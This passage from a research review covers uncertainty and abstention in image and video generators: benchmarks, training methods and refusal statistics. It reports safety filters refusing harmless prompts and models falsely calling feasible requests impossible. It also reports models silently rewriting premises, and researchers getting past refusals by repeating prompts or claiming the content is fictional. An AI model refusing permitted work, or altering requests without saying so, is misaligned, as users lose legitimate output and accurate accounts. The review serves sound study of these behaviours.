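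Two other results suggest that EMoE detects more than the language. Among Finnish prompts containing "pizza", a word that Finnish shares with English, 47% were in the least uncertain quarter, compared with 22% of English prompts containing it. Berry and colleagues show examples in which these Finnish prompts gave better pictures, but they don't report how often this happened. Across 25 languages, average uncertainty correlated with average CLIP score at −0.79. But averaging over 1,000 prompts per language removes most of the variation between individual prompts, so the correlation would be strong even if EMoE were poor at predicting which prompts fail within a language.

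A more direct test would use prompts in a single language, have people label whether each picture matches its prompt, and compute the AUROC for those labels. It should also use several noise samples per prompt. EMoE and PUNC each used one, so neither study shows how much a prompt's score depends on the noise.

### Asking about a vague prompt

A system that receives a vague prompt can ask a question instead of guessing or abstaining. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the expected improvement in the result once the system has the answer:

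$$V(a)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{x}\mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid o]\Big]-\max_{x}\mathbb{E}[U(x)]$$

where *a* is the question, *o* the user's answer, *x* the result and *U* its usefulness to the user. Suppose a user asks for "a photo of a bat", and the picture is worth 1 if it shows the right kind of bat and 0 otherwise. If half of all users mean the animal, a guess is worth 0.5 and a picture drawn after asking is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.5. If 95% mean the animal, the question is worth only 0.05, and many users would rather not be asked. As with Chow's rule for abstention, the system should ask only if the benefit exceeds the cost.

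Earlier systems, such as the one in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024), relied on instructions to produce good questions. Pranav M R and colleagues instead trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask them. They took long descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid 1 to 15 of them and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model could question a simulated user, a second language model that had the full description, before writing a prompt for the image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that the prompt contained.

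The table shows the share recovered on 78 descriptions not used in training.

| Model | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Without questions, the trained model did no better than the untrained one, so it had not just learned to guess common details. The untrained model's questions were of little use, which suggests that instructing a model to ask may not be enough. The trained model still recovered 69.1% when the simulated user could lose patience and stop answering.

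The trained models' questions were also 22 to 37 words longer, and the answers were longer. The models may have learned to ask about several details at once. In tests where the models chose when to stop asking, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 points, but by 6 to 17 points after adjusting for the number and length of questions and answers. The trained models also tended to stop too early, and recovered 7 to 13 points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail.

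In another study, 76 people completed 456 sessions in which they tried to get the system to reproduce a photograph they were shown. Pranav M R and colleagues report that the trained model produced significantly closer matches than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. Both models asked questions, so the study did not compare asking with generating an image immediately. Participants could also look at the picture they wanted, whereas many users have only a rough idea and may not be able to answer a detailed question.

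Asking the user questions helps less when the prompt is unfamiliar. If a user explains that a medlar is a small brown fruit, the generator may draw something close, but no typed description would enable it to draw Kishida's face accurately.

### Uncertainty in video generators

Mei and colleagues' method, S-QUBED, separates vague from unfamiliar prompts for video generators. Like PUNC, it needs no access to the generator's internals.

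1. A language model writes ten more detailed versions of the prompt. "A cat doing something" might become "a black cat jumping" or "a cat eating on a couch".
2. The generator makes ten videos from each detailed version.
3. An encoder converts the detailed prompts and the videos into vectors.
4. The method estimates an entropy from how widely each group of vectors spreads.

If ℓ is the original prompt, *Z* a detailed version and *V* a video, Mei and colleagues write the total uncertainty as

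$$h(V\mid\ell)=\underbrace{h(Z\mid\ell)}_{\text{vague prompt}}+\underbrace{h(V\mid Z)}_{\text{lack of knowledge}}$$

The equation does not hold in general, because the right-hand side is the entropy of the detailed prompt and the video together, which can be larger than the entropy of the video alone. For example, if two equally probable detailed prompts always led to the same video, the video would have an entropy of 0, but the right-hand side would be 0.69 nats.

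The second term is also an imperfect measure of missing knowledge, because good videos may differ from each other and bad ones may share a mistake. Mei and colleagues open with an example in which the generator was prompted for "Jeff Einstein" walking on a beach and showed Albert Einstein. If it did so in all ten videos, the second term would be low despite the mistake.

Mei and colleagues tested S-QUBED on one generator, Cosmos-Predict2, with about 40,000 videos. They measured accuracy as the CLIP similarity between the generated videos and the real video the prompt described. Higher total uncertainty correlated with lower accuracy on both datasets, at a confidence level of 99% on Panda-70M but only 89.9% on VidGen-1M. When they tested the two terms separately on each dataset, only one of the four correlations reached the usual 95% level.

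The accuracy measure favours this result. Many good videos can fit a vague prompt but look nothing like the real one, so they score as inaccurate even if a user would accept them. Mei and colleagues also chose CLIP similarity from four candidates because it correlated best with human judgements of how vague ten prompts were. The method generates 100 videos to assess one prompt, which would rule out most practical uses. They could not test Veo 3, a commercial generator, partly because access was limited to 5 to 20 videos a month.

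A single uncertainty score per prompt is often too coarse for robots that use generated video to predict the results of their movements, because part of a prediction may be reliable while the rest is not. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) presents C³, a method that trains a video generator together with a small probe that estimates uncertainty for each patch of each frame. A robot could then rely on only the first second of a prediction, or ignore only the region around an object that changes shape. This is partial abstention, like withholding the doubtful claims in a description. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes research on uncertainty in image and video generators as still sparse, and calls for methods that need less compute and have provable guarantees, including for situations unlike the training data.

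## Declining image requests that cannot be met

No picture shows a triangle with four corners, so a request for one is infeasible: no picture satisfies every stated constraint. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, define this formally for image editing. An editor receives a picture *x* and an instruction *u*, which sets constraints *C₁, …, C_m* on what to change and what to leave alone. The valid results form the set

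$$\mathcal{Y}(x,u)=\{y:\;C_i(x,u,y)=1\ \text{for every } i\}$$

where *Cᵢ* is 1 if picture *y* meets constraint *i* and 0 otherwise. The request is feasible if this set contains at least one picture and infeasible if it is empty. Whether a particular model could find a valid picture makes no difference.

For example, a user might ask a model to draw a red line from the start of a maze to its end, through white cells only and without crossing walls. If a wall separates the start from the end, every possible drawing breaks a rule. The model can still draw a line through the wall, and the result may look like a solution at a glance.

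Shi and colleagues call the right response to an image request that cannot be met "visual abstention", which means that the model outputs text saying the request has no valid result and produces no image. Output that mentions a wall in the text but still draws through it in the image does not count as abstention.

### Pairs of feasible and infeasible requests

The Draw-or-Decline benchmark contains 1,050 pairs of requests, 150 in each of seven categories. Each pair has one feasible and one infeasible request that are otherwise as similar as possible, so a model has to check the picture to tell them apart.

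For mazes, a program generates a grid with exactly one path from start to end. It then makes an unsolvable version by walling off one cell on that path that is at least four moves from either end. Both mazes come with the same instruction, and a search algorithm confirms that only the original has a solution.

The other six categories use everyday scenes and cover changes in material, pose, motion, arrangement, contact with substances such as water, and the passage of time. In these categories, the picture stays the same and the instruction changes. One infeasible instruction is to apply a coating to a car's rear spoiler, but the car has no spoiler. Another is to dry out "the third pond from the left" in a picture with one pond. Two AI models wrote these instructions, and both had to agree that no valid edit existed. Three people then reviewed the selected requests and replaced four of them.

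The labels for everyday scenes depend on a rule that an edit must leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Without this rule, an editor could add a missing spoiler and then coat it, which some users would be happy with. The mazes are clearer cases because the instruction itself forbids crossing walls.

Shi and colleagues tested eight open unified multimodal models, which both read and produce images. They measured how often each model correctly carried out feasible requests (editing success) and how often it described a request as impossible (refusal). Another model, Kimi-K3, judged the responses. Its judgements matched those of the majority of three human annotators on 98.5% of sampled refusal judgements and 97.0% of sampled editing judgements.

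Some of the models always produce a picture, even after writing that the request is impossible, so the scoring gives credit for a written refusal whether or not a picture follows. This makes the figures generous, since users of these models would still receive an invalid picture.

The table shows results for the plain request and for the same request with a reminder that, if no solution meets the constraints, the model should say so and briefly explain why.

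| Model | Editing success, plain | Infeasible refused, plain | Editing success, reminder | Infeasible refused, reminder | Feasible refused, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL | 68.4% | 0.4% | 68.3% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| SenseNova-U1.0 | 64.0% | 0.5% | 63.9% | 16.9% | 5.2% |
| UniReason | 52.8% | 0.1% | 51.9% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Uni-CoT | 42.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 40.4% | 25.0% |
| BAGEL | 36.8% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 55.0% | 28.9% |
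| InternVL-U | 32.0% | 0.2% | 28.3% | 28.1% | 17.6% |
| BAGEL-Canvas | 9.8% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| ThinkMorph | 8.0% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 57.5% | 35.6% |

With the plain request, almost no model refused anything, regardless of how well it could edit. UniREdit-BAGEL was the best editor and solved 51.3% of the solvable mazes, but it refused none of the unsolvable ones. The study did not include OpenAI's or Google's commercial image generators, so these figures may not apply to them.

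### Accepting or rewriting a false premise

Shi and colleagues read the reasoning that five of the models wrote for all 1,050 infeasible requests. In at least 96.8% of each model's responses, the reasoning contained no acknowledgement that the request was impossible.

In *premise acceptance*, the model plans the edit as if the request made sense. One request was to tip over the second wine glass from the right in a picture with a single glass. BAGEL planned to tip "the second wine glass from the right" without checking whether there was one. In other cases, including about half of the responses from UniREdit-BAGEL and UniReason, the reasoning describes an object that is not in the picture.

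In *premise rewriting*, the model changes the request into a feasible one without telling the user. Uni-CoT, for example, planned to tip "the wine glass", meaning the only glass in the picture. SenseNova-U1.0 rewrote the premise in 52.5% of its responses. Rewriting may well give the user what they wanted if they miscounted. But a user who wanted a different glass or uploaded the wrong photograph would get no warning.

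At most 2.9% of any model's responses contained reasoning that identified the problem but planned the edit anyway. By contrast, the language models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. The image models may still represent the conflict internally, as the probes on TRAPSBench suggest for video questions, but Shi and colleagues did not examine the image models' activations.

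Training data may be part of the reason, because developers who build datasets for image editing often remove infeasible instructions. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks whether the object named in an instruction exists in the picture, and discards instructions that never pass its checks. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) uses a vision-language model to reject instructions to change or remove an absent object. Filters like these keep bad examples out of training, but they also leave the editor with no examples of requests it should decline.

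### Reminders and separate models

The reminder made every model refuse more, but it also caused many false refusals, as similar instructions do in question answering. BAGEL refused 55.0% of infeasible requests and 28.9% of feasible ones. BAGEL-Canvas refused feasible requests more often than infeasible ones.

Half of the benchmark's requests are infeasible, which makes BAGEL's refusals look more useful than they would be in practice. If only 50 of 1,000 requests were infeasible, BAGEL would, at the same rates, refuse about 28 of those and 275 of the other 950, so only about 9% of its refusals would be correct.

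The reminder's drawbacks are also larger than the table shows. Editing success includes correct pictures even when the model had just written that the request was impossible. If BAGEL stopped whenever it wrote a refusal, and its false refusals were spread evenly across easy and hard edits, its editing success would be about 25% instead of 34.7%.

Shi and colleagues also split the work between two models. A vision-language model wrote an editing instruction based on the picture and the request, and an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, carried it out. The table shows three of the four vision-language models they tried.

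| Vision-language model | Editing success, plain | Infeasible refused, plain | Editing success, reminder | Infeasible refused, reminder | Feasible refused, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.0% | 53.9% | 20.7% | 84.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 81.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 67.1% | 38.6% | 48.9% | 83.6% | 27.8% |

These models detected far more infeasible requests than the unified models did, even without a reminder. But with the plain request, the pipeline had no way to stop, so the vision-language model still had to write an instruction and the editor drew a picture.

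That seems easy to fix by adding a check that stops the editor whenever the reasoning concludes that a request is impossible. Without a reminder, Qwen3-VL-8B called 53.9% of infeasible requests impossible and only 1.0% of feasible ones, so this check would give better abstention than any of the unified models. Shi and colleagues did not test this. In their reminder condition, the vision-language model could stop the editor, but the reminder also made it refuse far too often. Editing success fell further than it did for the unified models, partly because a false refusal now stopped the editor from making a picture.

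### Training a model to draw or decline

Since prompting did not work well, Shi and colleagues trained a model on both feasible and infeasible requests. Their method, VisTA, puts the decision to edit or abstain in the text that comes before the picture. For a feasible request, the training response plans the edit in text and then gives the edited picture. For an infeasible one, it explains which requirement the editor cannot meet and ends with a marker that means "abstain", without a picture.

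The training loss has one part for text and one for pictures:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{text}}}\sum_i \ell_{\text{text}}(r_i\mid x_i,u_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{image}}}\sum_i F_i\,\ell_{\text{image}}(y_i\mid x_i,u_i,r_i)$$

Here *rᵢ* is the target text for example *i*, *yᵢ* is the target picture, and *Fᵢ* is 1 for a feasible request and 0 for an infeasible one. The text loss is cross-entropy, and the picture loss is flow matching. *N*text and *N*image are the numbers of text and picture tokens the model must predict in the batch.

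Each batch contains four pairs. The model learns to write text from all eight responses, but it learns to generate pictures from only the four feasible ones, because *Fᵢ* removes the infeasible ones from the second sum. The picture loss is an average over only the picture tokens present, so adding infeasible examples does not dilute it.

The training set has 38,224 pairs from the same seven categories as the benchmark, including 5,200 maze pairs. Shi and colleagues made VisTA-BAGEL by training UniREdit-BAGEL, the best editor in their test, for about 58 GPU-hours. The table compares VisTA-BAGEL with UniREdit-BAGEL and two variants, all tested without a reminder.

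| Model | Editing success | Infeasible refused |
|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL (starting point) | 68.4% | 0.4% |
| Trained on feasible requests only | 72.0% | 0.3% |
| Trained with generic refusals | 66.3% | 80.1% |
| VisTA-BAGEL | 74.3% | 93.0% |

VisTA-BAGEL refused 0.8% of feasible requests. If 50 of 1,000 requests were infeasible, it would refuse about 47 of them and about 8 of the 950 feasible ones, so about 86% of its refusals would be correct.

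Comparing VisTA-BAGEL with the model trained only on feasible requests separates the effect of training on refusals from that of extra practice at editing. The model trained only on feasible requests still refused almost nothing, which fits the idea that editors don't learn to decline from feasible examples. Its editing success was only 2.3 points (24 requests) lower than VisTA-BAGEL's. Shi and colleagues trained each model only once and note that a gap this small is close to the judge's error rate. They conclude that learning to refuse did not harm editing, and do not claim that it helped.

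Most of VisTA-BAGEL's improvement at editing came from mazes, where success rose from 51.3% to 88.0%. Average success over the other six categories rose only from 71.2% to 72.0%.

The variant with generic refusals tests whether the explanations matter by replacing the reasoning for every infeasible example with a standard statement that mentions neither the picture nor the instruction. The refusal rate for unsolvable mazes fell from 96.0% to 41.3%, while the rate for the other categories fell from 92.4% to 86.6%. Recognizing an unsolvable maze takes more work than noticing a missing object because the model has to follow the corridors, and writing out the steps probably helps with that.

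VisTA-BAGEL also gave the verified reason in 91.8% of its responses to infeasible requests, so nearly all of its refusals were based on a real conflict. Most studies of question answering provide weaker evidence because they seldom check the reason for a refusal.

#### Categories left out of training

Shi and colleagues trained two more models, each with one category left out, to test whether high scores on familiar categories carry over to new ones. The model trained without mazes still refused 94.0% of unsolvable mazes. The model trained without changes of motion refused 90.7% of infeasible requests of that kind, compared with 91.3% for VisTA-BAGEL.

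The maze model probably did not refuse many solvable mazes, because it solved 48.0% of them, close to the 51.3% that UniREdit-BAGEL solved. But Shi and colleagues do not report its false refusals on mazes, and it could in principle have reached 94.0% by refusing most mazes.

These tests still use requests built the same way as the training requests. The everyday pictures are synthetic, and the same two AI models wrote the infeasible instructions for both sets. An infeasible request could be harder to recognize when it comes from a real user who words it carelessly and the photograph is cluttered.

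### Possible requests that the model gets wrong

Draw-or-Decline tests whether a model recognizes impossible requests, but not whether it can tell that a possible request is beyond its skill. VisTA-BAGEL completed 74.3% of the feasible requests and refused only 0.8%, so it produced a wrong picture for about 25%.

Its results can be converted into coverage and selective risk. VisTA-BAGEL produced a picture for about 53% of the benchmark's equal mix of requests, and 30% of those pictures were wrong. UniREdit-BAGEL produced a picture every time and was wrong on about 66%. If every request were feasible, VisTA-BAGEL's risk would still be 25%. Reducing that risk further would require both a judgement about feasibility and a confidence score, such as the ones for single pictures or prompts.

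Models can also mislabel a difficult request as impossible. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, tested this by accident. The prompts in their benchmark, VVRBench, describe arrangements of coloured shapes. A program writes each prompt by placing shapes at random, listing statements that are true of the arrangement, and selecting some of them, so at least one picture always satisfies it. Constraints generated separately could contradict each other. For example, "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A" are compatible in pairs but not all together.

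The table shows results on the 720 hardest prompts.

| Model | No picture returned | Correct pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 39 | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 3 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | 2 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 1 | 4.6% |
| GPT-Image-1-mini | 0 | 0.3% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0 | 10.3% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 0 | 21.4% |

One reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image contained the false claim that red squares cannot all be in one column unless they are also all in the same row. Squares stacked in a column are in different rows, so both conditions can be met. Gemini 3 Pro Image refused a prompt on the grounds that 19 squares cannot fit into a grid with 12 cells, although the prompt assigned only ten of them to the grid.

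These are false refusals, since a valid picture exists. But declining may still have been the right decision, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew a correct picture for only 1.1% of the prompts. Under Chow's rule, a model with that chance of success should decline unless abstaining is almost as bad as drawing a wrong picture. The fault was in describing the request as contradictory, which might lead the user to change a good prompt.

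In another reply, the same model wrote that it could not keep track of so many rules. This explanation is closer to correct, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image did produce a valid picture for that prompt.

A model's refusal rate also did not correspond to its success rate. GPT-Image-1-mini had the lowest success rate and never declined. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated an image for 681 of the 720 prompts, and about 99% of those images were wrong. On an easier set of 820 prompts, it was right 46% of the time and returned no image for 14 prompts.

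### Leaving the picture unchanged

An image editor can also ignore an instruction it cannot carry out. The editor in *CAMILA* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) checks whether each instruction fits the picture, applies those that do, and ignores the rest. If a user asks it to paint a car black and remove a dog from a picture with no dog, it should paint the car and change nothing else.

This form of partial abstention suits requests with several parts. Declining the whole request would deny the user a black car because of a mistake about the dog.

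If a request contains only one instruction and it is infeasible, an editor that ignores it would return the original picture. This is less harmful than adding an invented object, but the user cannot tell whether the request was impossible, the editor failed, or the change is too small to see. A program that receives the picture might treat the edit as complete. Shi and colleagues do not count an unchanged picture as abstention, because the model has still produced a picture. An editor could avoid this ambiguity by making the possible changes and stating in text which ones it left out.

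### Safety refusals

Image generators often withhold pictures for safety reasons, and users may find these refusals hard to tell from abstention. Some systems return only an error message or a black picture, and in Li and colleagues' tests, 14 of the 62 responses without a picture were empty.

Safety filters also reject many harmless prompts. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request to illustrate a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. They tested five systems on 1,800 of these and on 1,785 harmful prompts.

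| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% |

Systems that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But DALL-E 3's developer interface refused more harmful prompts than FLUX1.1 Pro and about half as many harmless ones. On prompts about illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused harmless ones more often (72.5%) than harmful ones (58.4%). For example, it refused a request for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted one for a realistic scene of people planning them.

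These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Cheng and colleagues kept prompts that another model often refused. The systems also date from 2024 or earlier.

Rewriting prompts can reduce the refusals, but as with premise rewriting, the user often gets a picture of something they did not ask for. When a language model reworded the harmless prompts about illegal activities, the DALL-E 3 website's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%. People judged that only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

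Newer systems still differ widely in how often they return no picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used neutral descriptions of people in everyday scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of these prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image for 21.2%. Most of the missing pictures were for prompts in the race, religion and profession categories. The same Gemini model failed to return a picture for only 0.4% of Li and colleagues' hardest prompts about coloured shapes, which were far more difficult to draw. The prompts' subject therefore seems a more likely cause of the missing pictures than their difficulty.

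Trying again can help to tell a safety refusal from an infeasible request. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. The researchers overcame some of the refusals in the study by repeating the prompt, but for others they had to add that the content was fictional. Neither change would make an infeasible request possible, such as drawing a path through a blocked maze.
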